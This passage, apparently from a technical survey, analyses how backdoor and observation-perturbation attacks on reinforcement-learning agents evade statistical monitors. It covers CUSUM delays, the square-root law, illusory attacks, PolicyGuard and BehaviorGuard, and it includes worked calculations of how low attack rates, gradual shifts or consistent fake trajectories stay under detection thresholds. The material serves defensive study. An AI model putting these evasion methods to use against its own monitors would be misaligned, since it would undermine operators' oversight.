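The second experiment uses a system whose state is two numbers. A controller keeps both near zero despite random noise, and is strong enough that at most about 13% of a typical disturbance remains at the next step. The attacker adds his own input at every step from step 25 onwards. A weight β sets how much he values damage relative to staying hidden. Damage is measured as the state's average squared distance from zero.

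Russo and Proutiere simulated β at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, and both the damage and the evidence increased with β. At about 0.373 the system reaches the edge of instability, and beyond that point no attack in their model stays stealthy. Their formulas allow a rough calculation of the trade-off if the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction, an assumption that reproduces the limit of 0.373:

| β | Average squared distance from zero | Information rate |
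|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 9.4 | 2.0 |

The attacker can raise the deviation by a quarter while giving the monitor little evidence per step. More than quadrupling the deviation gives the monitor about seventy times as much evidence per step.

The attacker could interfere at every step in both experiments. Russo and Proutiere limited or penalised the evidence of an attack rather than the number of altered steps, so their results do not show what happens when the attack rate falls.

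### Why the attack rate counts twice

Let P be the distribution of what the monitor reads on a clean step and Q its distribution on a triggered step. The monitor might read an image, an action or an anomaly score. If the attacker triggers each step independently with probability p, the monitor's readings follow the mixture

M = (1 − p)P + pQ.

The information rate is the KL divergence of M from P. To see how it depends on p, let r = (Q − P)/P, which measures how much more or less likely a reading is on a triggered step. Each reading then has a score of ln(M/P) = ln(1 + pr), which is close to pr − p²r²/2 when pr is small. In the average over all readings, the terms in p cancel, because readings that become more likely under attack are balanced by others that become less likely. What remains is

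I ≈ p²χ²/2, with χ² = Σ (Q − P)²/P,

where the sum runs over all possible readings. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how different a triggered step looks from a clean one. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, proves upper and lower bounds that confirm this approximation for small p.

The evidence a monitor gets per step is roughly proportional to the square of the attack rate p, for two reasons. Only a share p of the steps carries a trigger, and a monitor designed for rare triggers must give each suspicious reading less weight, since the reading probably came from a clean step. At a tenth of the rate, the monitor gets about a hundredth of the evidence per step, so detection takes about a hundred times as long. The attacker therefore shows about ten times as many triggers before being detected.

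This result holds only if clean steps can also produce every reading that a trigger produces. Otherwise χ² is infinite.

Russo and Proutiere's method for finding stealthy attacks does not make full use of this effect, because it replaces I with an upper bound to make the problem solvable. For triggers at random steps, the bound is p times the KL divergence of Q from P, so it falls only in proportion to p. The bound equals the evidence the monitor would get if it were given the steps to examine, so it overstates how easy it is to detect rare, randomly timed attacks.

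### How many triggers fit into the noise

Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean steps and 50% of triggered ones. Over 10,000 clean steps, it raises about 100 flags, and this count typically varies by about 10. Each trigger adds about half a flag on average, so 20 triggers add about 10 flags, which is no more than the ordinary variation. Over a million steps, the count varies by about 100 flags, enough to hide about 200 triggers. The attacker can therefore hide only ten times as many triggers in a hundred times as many steps.

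In general, the evidence over n steps with k triggers is about k²χ²/(2n), so it stays constant if k grows as √n. Researchers call this the square-root law and developed it for messages rather than attacks. In covert communication, a sender transmits over a noisy channel while a warden tries to detect whether anyone is transmitting. The sender leaves the channel idle most of the time and changes a few symbols. Bloch explains that the changes look like ordinary noise if there are at most on the order of √n of them. According to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), the same law holds in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures or other data.

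Bloch's paper also gives a limit on how well any test can do. A monitor that guesses blindly has false-alarm and missed-attack probabilities that add up to 1. With total evidence of 0.01, no monitor can get that sum below 0.9. For the detector above, χ² is about 24, so this amount of evidence corresponds to an average of about 3 triggers in 10,000 steps, or 29 in a million steps.

The square-root law can still hold against a better monitor. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) gives the warden the protocol, the timing and the calibration data, and in that model the length of the hidden message still grows as √n. The warden's advantages change only the constant factor. For a monitor of agents, the equivalent advantage is a higher χ², which reduces the number of triggers that stay hidden, though that number still grows as √n.

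The law covers neither triggers that clean steps could never produce nor triggers that look exactly like clean steps to the monitor.

### A worked example with three attack rates

The law applies to a fixed block of steps, but a monitor does not know when the attack begins. For the hypothetical detector with 1% and 50% flag rates, CUSUM's delays are calculated from the exact KL divergence at each attack rate, not measured. T is a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten images a second.

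| Attack rate | Information rate | Delay by ln(T)/I | Triggers by then | Corrected delay | Triggers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 240 steps | 24 | 165 steps | 16 |
| 1% | 0.0011 | 13,000 steps | 130 | 5,500 steps | 55 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | over 1 million steps | over 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 150 |

As the attack rate falls from 10% to 1%, the delay given by the simple formula grows about 54-fold instead of a hundredfold. The approximation for small p is inaccurate at a rate of 10% because flags are almost six times as common as normal. As the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the delay grows 88-fold.

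The delay of over a million steps at 0.1% can't be right, because this monitor raises an alarm about once in a million steps even if nobody attacks. The simple formula assumes that the attack stays the same as T grows. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows T and weakens the attack as T increases. They found that the delay is then about ln(T × I)/I, as long as T × I is large. The corrected delays in the table come from a fuller version of their formulas and are least reliable at 10%, where a single flag can push the total well past the threshold.

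T × I is the evidence that would build up over T, the average time between false alarms. If it is around 1 or lower, the monitor's delay in detecting a real attack is of the same order as T. Ramtin and colleagues call such an attacker covert.

Russo and Proutiere also calculated the total damage before the alarm, assuming that the damage per step is a power of the information rate. If the damage per step is proportional to the attack rate, the exponent is one half, and the most damage an attacker can do before detection grows as √T, where T is the average time between false alarms. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer then allows about ten times as much damage. The increase is much smaller if the attacker keeps to one rate instead of adjusting it to the monitor.

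Detection delay depends on the square of the attack rate only because the detector often flags clean steps. Suppose it flags one clean step in a million and half of the triggered ones. The monitor can then raise the alarm at the first flag, which comes after two triggers on average, whether they are ten steps apart or a thousand. Halving the attack rate doubles the delay in steps but gives the attacker no additional triggers.

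### Bursts and critical states

The calculation so far assumes that triggers fall on random, independent steps. This assumption fails for BAFFLE's bursts and for triggers at critical states, both of which can give a monitor more evidence than random, independent triggers would at the same attack rate.

During a burst every step has a trigger, so a monitor designed to detect bursts doesn't have to discount each flag. In the example, a flag then scores ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.9, and a step without a flag scores ln(0.50/0.99), or −0.7. The score averages 1.6 per step during a burst, so the total reaches a threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, after about nine steps. If the detector's errors are independent, the monitor would usually catch a burst of 20 triggers before it was half over.

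Similarly, triggering only at critical states makes an attack easier to detect if the monitor can identify those states. Suppose that 5% of the driving agent's steps are next to barriers and the attacker triggers only there, at an overall rate of 0.1%. The rate among those steps is then 2%. A monitor that ignores all other steps gets about sixteen times as much evidence from the same triggers, and by the corrected formulas it needs about 22 triggers to raise the alarm instead of 150.

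Russo and Proutiere's analysis allows for some of this dependence because it scores each state given the previous state and action. Their long-run average still requires a process that runs indefinitely and settles into a stable pattern, which describes a warehouse better than a drive that ends in a crash.

### Falling returns as evidence

Damage can reveal an attack through the agent's rewards. In their main analysis, Russo and Proutiere assume that the agent calculates its reward from the state and the action it chose, so rewards provide no separate evidence. Their appendix considers rewards that come from the environment and depend on the action actually carried out. The information rate then has a second term, the KL divergence of the rewards under attack from the normal rewards. If the rewards are deterministic, a single unexpected value can reveal the attack.

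Russo and Proutiere also show how to calculate the least detectable attack that lowers the average reward to a given level, again using their upper bound on I. A defender could use this to compare policies by how detectable an attack must be to do a given amount of damage.

The returns in the driving study with 100 triggers per drive can be used to estimate how much evidence of an attack each drive provides. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors over 100 drives, and multiplying these by 10 gives the standard deviation for single drives. If the returns are normally distributed, an attack changes only their mean, and the monitor knows the size of the change, then the evidence per drive is d²/2, where d is the drop in mean return divided by the standard deviation without an attack.

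For red patches at random moments, the drop of 38 points is 0.29 standard deviations, which gives 0.043 units of evidence per drive. With one false alarm per 1,000 drives, the simple formula gives a delay of about 160 drives. The correction matters for a signal this weak and reduces the delay to about 67 drives, or 6,700 triggers.

Noise patches at chosen moments lower the return by 281 points, or three standard deviations. Each drive then gives 4.6 units of evidence, so a monitor would detect the attack after about two drives. Better timing made the attack far more damaging and far easier to detect from the returns alone.

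These delays are rough because they assume that the returns are equally spread with and without attacks, and that the size of the fall in returns is known in advance. In the chosen-moment test, the spread rose from 93 to 165 under attack, and in real monitoring the size of the fall would not be known in advance. Detecting attacks from returns is also slower than checking each step. If a drive lasts about 1,000 steps, the attack rate in this study is about 10%, and at that rate the step-by-step detector in the worked example would raise the alarm during the first drive.

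### An unknown attack and a short drive

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states CUSUM's guarantee for a known post-change distribution. When that distribution is unknown, a wrong guess about the attack rate can be enough to disable the monitor. Suppose CUSUM is tuned for triggers on 10% of steps, and the detector again flags 1% of clean steps and 50% of triggered ones. Each flag adds 1.77 to the total, and each step without a flag subtracts 0.05. If the true attack rate is 1%, flags appear on only 1.49% of steps, so the total falls by an average of 0.024 per step. It keeps returning to zero, and the alarm sounds only after an unusual run of flags. The total trends upward only if the attack rate is above about 3.6%.

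Russo and Proutiere also tested a detector that works without prior knowledge of the attack. It estimates the attacked distribution from recent observations, using 38 windows of up to 190 steps. Again, the random attack was the hardest of the three to detect. The attacker in these experiments could interfere every day. But at an attack rate of 0.1%, a 190-step window would contain no trigger about 83% of the time, so the detector would have little data for its estimate.

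The monitor also needs an accurate model of normal operation. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the share of flagged steps in the example rises from 1% to 1.049%. If the agent uses a camera, a change in the weather could easily cause the same increase. Bloch cites several studies in which uncertainty about the channel's normal noise lets a sender transmit more than the square-root law allows, and an attacker could similarly benefit from a defender's uncertainty.

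A more basic problem is that a short episode may end before CUSUM has seen enough triggers. A 1,000-step drive at an attack rate of 1% contains about 10 triggers, but CUSUM needs about 55 to detect the attack. If the monitor resets after every drive, it will usually miss the attack. If it carries its total over, it needs five or six attacked drives, any of which may end in a crash. Sun and colleagues' attack in TORCS usually needed only one altered observation. Against an attack like this, the detector in the example would flag the altered image half the time, but it also raises about ten false flags in every clean 1,000-step drive, so a single flag would not be enough for an alarm.

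## Attacks that keep observations statistically normal: the illusory-attack study

An attacker who alters fewer observations usually gives a monitor less evidence. Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2024) instead studied an attacker who may alter every observation, as long as the sequence that reaches the agent looks like one from an ordinary episode. If such an attack does serious damage and monitors miss it, an attacker doesn't need a low attack rate to stay hidden.

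### A limit on the whole trajectory

A trajectory is everything the agent observes and does in one episode. Let ρ be the probability distribution of trajectories without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution when the attacker follows the policy ν. An ε-illusory attack is the ν that makes the victim's expected return as low as possible while satisfying

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε.

The limit applies to whole trajectories, so it also covers sequences like the vanishing lorry, in which each image is normal by itself.

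The value of ε limits how well any monitor can detect the attack. By an inequality that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes can detect at most about 6% of attacked episodes if ε is 0.01, 17% if ε is 0.1 and 69% if ε is 1. Evidence from separate episodes adds up, so 100 episodes with a limit of 0.01 each have a combined limit of 1. The attacker in this study doesn't know how many episodes the monitor will collect, which is a reason to choose a small ε.

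The paper's divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the formula for detection delay. Suppose the attacker leaves 99 episodes in 100 alone and in the hundredth shows the agent an image that could never occur normally. The divergence is only 0.01 in the paper's order but infinite in the other, and a monitor that recognises the image as impossible catches the attacker the first time he uses it. A small ε therefore keeps the share of detectable episodes low, but it doesn't ensure that each attack goes undetected.

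This problem disappears when ε is zero. A perfect illusory attack is any attack that changes something the agent observes and still has a divergence of zero. The true states may be far from normal, but the observations and actions have exactly their normal distribution, so a monitor cannot use them to detect the attack, however many episodes it collects. The guarantee covers only the trajectory, which does not include rewards, so an operator who measures the real outcome separately can still notice that something is wrong.

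### A task with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that lasts one step. It starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong. The returns in the paper imply that the right action earns 2 more than the wrong one in state 1, and 1/2 more in state 2. If wrong actions earn 0, the expected return without an attack is

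1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

An attacker with no limit always shows the agent the other state, so the agent always chooses wrongly and its return is 0. But the agent sees state 1 in two-thirds of the episodes instead of one-third, so a monitor that counts states will detect the attack.

The perfect illusory attack makes each state appear as often as it would without an attack. The attacker always disguises state 1 as state 2, because mistakes in state 1 lose the most reward. To keep state 1 appearing in one-third of the episodes, the attacker also disguises state 2 as state 1 half of the time. The agent acts correctly only in the other half of the state 2 episodes, so its return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

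Now add a more cautious attacker, who disguises state 1 half of the time and never touches state 2. The last column uses the same order of distributions as the formula for detection delay:

| Attack | Observations altered | Expected return | Evidence per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| State 1 disguised half the time | 17% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Perfect illusory | 67% | 0.17 | 0 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 0.23 |

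The cautious attacker alters a quarter as many observations as the perfect illusory attacker and does less than half the damage. A CUSUM monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 episodes would detect the cautious attacker after about 100 episodes, but would never do better than chance against the perfect one. The perfect attacker's extra alterations hide the attack, because each disguised state 1 needs a disguised state 2 to balance it.

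To stay completely concealed, the attacker must give up one-sixth of the possible damage in this task. An attacker who accepts a limit of ε = 0.1 can lower the return to about 0.06.

### Imaginary episodes in four simulators

The main experiments used CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In the standard versions of these tasks, only the starting position is random, and each starting position is as likely as its mirror image. In the perfect illusory attack, the attacker shows the agent the mirror image of the true start, then runs a simulation from there using the agent's actions. The agent sees an ordinary episode, but it is choosing actions for the simulated system that are also applied to the real one. Every observation is replaced, so the attack rate is 100%.

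Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained ε-illusory attackers by reinforcement learning. A long trajectory makes the KL divergence hard to compute, since the probability of each observation depends on everything before it. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis on the exact formulation, extended it to only two time steps. The main study used a substitute, D. This is the squared distance between the observation the attacker shows and the one the simulator would produce from the previous *shown* observation and the agent's action, averaged over the last 50 steps. The attacker's reward includes a penalty for this distance, with a weight λ that changes during training:

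λ ← max(λ + α(D − ε), 0),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises when the attack is too inconsistent and falls when there is room for more damage.

The experiment therefore limits prediction errors but does not establish a limit on the KL divergence. The difference matters in simulators with no randomness after the start, because an ideal monitor with the exact physics would detect any inconsistency. The learned attack can stay hidden only because a real monitor makes prediction errors.

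That monitor was PEDM, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, PEDM trains several neural networks on clean episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, from which the detector draws sample predictions. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest sample, so a close prediction from any one network is enough to give a step a low score.

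Franzmeyer and colleagues passed these scores to CUSUM and set the threshold so that 3% of clean episodes caused an alarm. They ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. For comparison, they used SA-MDP, a learned attack with the same limit on the size of each change but no incentive to hide. The table gives the average return, with the share of episodes detected in brackets. Changes in the SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks could be at most 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal reading is 1:

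| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory predicts. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point per step, the SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks ended the episode after about 9 and 11 steps, respectively. The detector had almost the same number of steps to analyze for each attack, so the difference in detection rates, 100% versus 3.7%, must come from the observations themselves.

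Keeping the changes small was not enough to hide an attack. When the limit on their size was reduced from 0.2 to 0.05, the detector still caught SA-MDP in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. At the same limit, MNP, a simpler attack that looks for a small misleading change at each step, lowered the CartPole return only from 500 to 485, but the detector caught it in 87% of episodes.

### Damage after counting detected episodes

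Franzmeyer and colleagues combine damage and detection in one score by treating each detected episode as a complete failure for the attacker. The next table shows damage before and after applying this rule to the results above. Damage is the fall in average return as a percentage of the largest fall for that task. The adjusted figures assume that detected and undetected episodes suffered the same average damage.

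| Task | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% → 0% | 66% → 64% | 85% → 82% |
| CartPole | 100% → 0% | 100% → 96% | 96% → 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% → 0% | 67% → 67% | 61% → 59% |
| Hopper | 100% → 4% | 71% → 70% | 16% → 16% |

Staying consistent costs the learned attacker about a third of the damage in three tasks and almost nothing in CartPole.

The adjustment favors the defender, because an alarm counts as full protection no matter when it comes. An alarm on the eighth step of a nine-step CartPole episode would prevent very little damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the rule a middle ground, since the response to an alarm could range from no action to prosecuting the attacker.

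The monitor also didn't check episode length, a rather obvious clue. Under the perfect illusory attack, a CartPole episode that should last 500 steps stops after about 30, although the pole in the falsified observations is probably still upright. Anyone who records episode lengths would notice this after very few episodes. The attack's definition compares trajectories over a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't account for an early end.

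### When a monitor is too quiet

The detector flagged 3.1% of clean HalfCheetah episodes but none under the ε-illusory attack. The attacked observations were therefore more predictable than normal ones, perhaps because the attacker's penalty rewards only predictability. An operator has only about a 4% chance of seeing no false alarm in 100 clean episodes, and about a 0.2% chance in 200. A long run without alarms is therefore evidence of an attack, but CUSUM as used here would not flag it because it accumulates only unusually high scores.

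A more recent detector can respond to scores that are too low. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, score each step by how far the likelihood of the observed transition is above or below its usual value at that point in an episode, then average over the last 20 steps. Their first design, ACTI, compared a forward model, which predicts the next state, with a backward model, which infers the previous one. The backward model brought no measurable benefit, so they recommend the version without it.

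In six simulated environments, ACTI had the best average result of 15 detectors, including PEDM. About 96% of the time, it gave a step after the start of a fault a higher score than a clean step at the same point in the episode. False alarms would still be a problem in practice, because at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps, ACTI also flags 12.8% of clean ones. For a driving agent that receives ten images a second, that is more than one false alarm a second.

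These tests used sensor faults, actuator faults and changed dynamics, but no attacker who tried to make the observations look normal to the detector. The detectors also suit faults that last. Averaging over 20 steps improved the results, but it reduces the effect of one strange observation to a twentieth. The team's earlier benchmark describes CUSUM as best for sustained shifts. A single jump can still set off either detector if it is large enough.

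Mittag and colleagues also point out that a detector that scores only transitions would miss an agent being in an unfamiliar situation if each transition were still easy to predict. They added a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, which brought no discernible gain in their tests. The added score wouldn't expose a perfect illusory attack either, because the agent observes familiar states as well as familiar transitions.

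### Ten human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could notice the attacks. They showed ten graduate-level students a video of each system working normally. The students then watched 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole clips of 10 frames each, six of each type, and judged whether each clip showed the same system as the first video. The clips presumably showed what the agent observed, since anyone watching the real pole would see it fall.

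These are the percentages of clips that the viewers judged to be different:

| Clip | Pendulum | CartPole | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Viewers noticed the two ordinary attacks more often than the illusory one. The gap of almost 50 points is too large to be due to chance, even in such a small group.

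The evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that people could not distinguish illusory attacks from clean clips, is much weaker. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 14 points fewer suspicious judgements to 11 points more. For Pendulum alone, it would run from 12 points fewer to 23 more. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study did not show that people can detect these attacks, but it did not rule it out either.

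The reported numbers also raise questions. Every percentage for a single task corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 54, the total that nine viewers with six clips each would produce, whereas ten viewers would produce 60. The paper lists a standard deviation beside each percentage, but each is a third of that percentage, so they don't measure how much the viewers differed.

Viewers called about a third of the clean clips suspicious, a false-alarm rate roughly ten times that of the automatic detector. Ten frames of CartPole cover only a fifth of a second of simulated time, so many answers may have been guesses. The illusory attack also differed slightly from the one in the detector experiments, with an extra penalty on the largest error in any one reading. The human and automatic detection rates are therefore not directly comparable.

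### One large jump or many small steps

A higher attack rate can leave less evidence, as a calculation with the imaginary driving agent shows. Suppose a monitor predicts the car's position in the lane from the previous image and the steering, and its prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the attacker shows the car two metres to the left in a single image, the error is 40 standard deviations. That gives 40²/2, or 800, units of evidence, and the next true image gives another 800. The attack rate in the 1,000-step drive is only 0.1%, but the monitor raises the alarm at once, when the policy has made only one wrong steering movement.

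Now suppose the attacker introduces the same displacement gradually, at 1 centimetre per image for 200 images. The policy keeps the car centred in the images it receives, so the real car slowly moves two metres to the right. Each image gives the monitor 0.02 units of evidence, so all 200 give 4, well below the threshold of 13.8 that corresponds to about one false alarm in a million steps. If the displacement takes 400 images, the total is only 2. In general, a displacement d in n equal steps gives d²/(2nσ²) units, where σ is the standard deviation of the normal error.

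Evidence per step falls with the square of the attack rate only if χ², which measures how much triggered steps differ from clean ones, stays the same. The attackers in the illusory-attack study try to make χ² nearly zero, which lets them alter every step. The attack rate is a good guide to which of two attacks is stealthier if both use the same trigger on the same agent at unpredictable moments, but a poor one if one attack interrupts the normal sequence of observations and the other continues it.

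A consistent attack is also hard for the attacker to end. If he shifts the car by two metres in the images and then suddenly returns to the true ones, the monitor detects the jump he had avoided. He has to keep altering images or reverse the shift gradually, so the attack has to be long.

Many backdoor triggers break the normal dynamics of the observations. For example, a patch inserted into one frame appears and disappears in a way that no real object would. A patch printed on the floor, however, moves through the camera image exactly as a floor marking should. A monitor of the dynamics may therefore detect nothing wrong once the patch is in view, although the patch itself may be unfamiliar.

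### The access behind the results

The attackers in Franzmeyer and colleagues' study had far more access than someone with a printed patch. They used the simulator's equations to decide what the agent should see next, and they could alter the entire observation at every step. For the learned attack, they trained against the victim's fixed policy for four million steps, while the victim had learned the task in one million.

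The observations were also small, with at most 17 numbers each. To attack the driving agent in the same way, an attacker would have to generate a realistic video of an imaginary drive that responds to the agent's steering in real time.

The defender trained the detector only on clean episodes and never updated it with examples of the attack. Updating it might have helped it catch more of the learned attacks. The attackers did not train against this detector, and some might have done more damage if they had. The detection rates for the ε-illusory attack hold only for this combination of attack and detector. Changing the detector would not help against a perfect illusory attack unless the monitor received additional information.

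A perfectly concealed attack doesn't always do much damage. In Hopper, the perfect attack lowered the return by only 29%. This is probably because the mirror image of Hopper's starting position is so close to the true one that actions suited to the imaginary robot also worked for the real robot for a while.

A sensor outside the attacker's control would make both kinds of illusion harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this "reality feedback" and report that an agent trained alongside an attacker can use it to become more robust. The robot in the floor-patch experiment had such a sensor, a laser range-finder. If the camera showed an imaginary corridor, its walls would have to appear at the same distances as the laser measured in the real corridor.

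## Monitors that check each step: three systems from 2026

Unlike an illusory attack, a backdoor trigger often makes at least one step look odd. Detection depends on whether the monitor evaluates that step by itself or averages it with the rest of the episode.

Suppose a monitor gives each step an anomaly score. On clean steps the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger raises the score by 5 on average. The imaginary driving agent meets one trigger in a 1,000-step drive. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single score exceeds 4 catches this trigger 84% of the time and gives a false alarm in about 3% of clean drives. A monitor that averages the scores over the whole drive, set to the same false-alarm rate, catches it only about 4% of the time, because one trigger raises the average by just 0.005. The drive would need about 18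 triggers for the averaging monitor to match the 84% detection rate. The averaging monitor also produces its result only after the drive is over, too late to block the action.

Averaging works better against many faint triggers. With 100 triggers that each raise the score by only 1, the averaging monitor catches 90% of attacks and the single-step monitor catches 15%.

Statisticians have studied the same choice as the problem of detecting a sparse mixture. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes this problem with the same kind of mixture that gave the information rate for rare triggers. Higher criticism is a test that compares the number of surprising observations with the number expected by chance, at many levels of surprise. Donoho and Jin show in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that the test succeeds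 wherever the best possible test does, without needing to know in advance how rare or strong the unusual observations are. The theory assumes independent observations, but the steps of an episode depend on each other.

Three monitors published in May and June 2026 check a running agent at every step. None uses higher criticism, and only two can act on what they detect.

### An uncertainty score for each step

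*PolicyGuard*, by Junfeng Guo and Heng Huang, measures how unfamiliar each observation-action pair is. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty is larger for inputs farther from the training examples. Guo and Huang trained this model on clean episodes to predict an episode's final reward, but the monitor uses only the uncertainty.

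The model takes complete episodes as input, but a monitor has only the steps so far, so PolicyGuard attaches endings from stored clean episodes to the current history. It calculates the uncertainty at the current step for each ending and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 endings.

The defender needs a clean environment and a lot of data, but not the policy's parameters or action probabilities. Guo and Huang used 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or as many as 4 million steps. At ten images a second, the driving agent would take 111 hours to produce that many.

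They tested the monitor on TrojDRL's patch triggers in three Atari games, and on the four robot games from the BACKDOORL study, in which the opponent's movements are the trigger. They also tested a second version of each attack, with a hard-coded backdoor in which an "if" statement switches from a normal policy to a failing one. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SHINE is an earlier defence that needs the complete episode before it can judge any step.

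| Game | PolicyGuard, learned backdoor | PolicyGuard, hard-coded backdoor | SHINE, learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.811 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.817 |
| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.829 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.766 | 0.827 | 0.781 |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.789 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.802 |
| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.816 |

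STRIP, a defence from image classification, did better on the learned Atari backdoors, averaging 0.900. But it needs the action probabilities, and its average fell to 0.482 on the hard-coded backdoors.

An operator cannot work out how many false alarms to expect from an AUROC alone. Guo and Huang report false positives only for Q-Inception, a backdoor attack from 2025. Against this attack, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. In Breakout, it caught 79.6% and wrongly flagged 9.7%.

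The monitor takes no action after an alarm. Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a safe default action or with a method that removes the trigger from the observation. The monitor ran about 9% faster than SHINE and slightly slower than STRIP.

### Four steps from a long trigger

The experiments provide little evidence about attack rate. The trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step, and then stayed on until the end of the game. It therefore started after about five steps on average, and would cover about 98% of a 200-step episode.

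Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the trigger appeared. They chose four because their backdoored agents usually needed at least seven consecutive wrong actions to fail in Atari games and ten in the robot games, so an alarm within four steps could still prevent the failure. That reasoning does not cover an attacker who waits for a critical state, since Sun and colleagues needed only one or two well-chosen steps.

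In the robot games, Guo and Huang also varied the trigger length from 5 to 20 steps. They write that the AUROC stayed above 0.85 at every length in You Shall Not Pass and in the ants' version of Run to Goal, but their main result for the ants' game was 0.766. If they counted the four scored steps from the start of the trigger, its length could hardly have mattered, because 5-step and 20-step triggers begin with the same four steps. They report no results for isolated triggers, different attack rates or different numbers of triggered steps.

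The paper also contains a proof that triggered steps get a higher average score than clean ones. The proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther than clean steps from the model's reference points for normal behaviour, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof would not apply to a backdoor that makes the agent do something it often does in similar situations.

### Attackers who know the monitor

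Guo and Huang also tested attackers who know how PolicyGuard works. In two of the robot games, the attacker replaced the usual failing behaviour with milder wrong actions. The attacker created these by adding noise to the victim's normal actions while keeping the uncertainty score at the level of clean play, then trained a policy to respond to the trigger with them.

The policy did not learn the backdoor at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, or even at 40%. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the policy played much worse without the trigger. Its uncertainty scores also rose well above normal once Guo and Huang had updated the monitor for the new policy. They conclude that an attacker cannot combine an effective attack, good performance without the trigger, and stealth.

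In Breakout, the attacker adjusted the trigger pattern to minimize the uncertainty score. The updated monitor still had an AUROC of 0.837 against this trigger, compared with 0.869 against the ordinary one. One explanation the paper gives is that the wrong actions change later observations, so the game drifts away from normal play even if the trigger looks normal.

These results support only the conclusion that two particular ways of evading the monitor failed in three games. Neither test included an attacker who reduced the number of triggered steps or waited for a critical state. The explanation about later observations is also less reassuring against such an attacker, because the game has little time to drift between a single wrong action and the damage it causes.

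Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that a backdoor added after training evaded two leading earlier defences. This does not contradict the PolicyGuard results, but it is a reason not to assume that a defence that stops known attacks will also stop new ones.

### Five flags in a row

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the policy's action probabilities instead of its observations. At each step, the monitor calculates a behavioural drift score,

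D_t = ½ Σ_k ((p_t,k − μ_k)/σ_k)²,

where p_t,k is the probability that the policy gives to action k at step t, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid division by zero.) With four actions, the average score on clean steps is 2.

The score does not take the situation into account. Suppose the driving agent gives going straight a probability of 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Each of the other three actions averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Here are two steps in the same sharp left bend:

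| Step | Straight | Left | Right | Brake | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, car takes the bend | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 44.6 |
| Triggered, car leaves the road | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.1 |

The monitor would flag the correct action and treat the dangerous one as normal. The score works best when the policy rarely prefers the attacker's target action.

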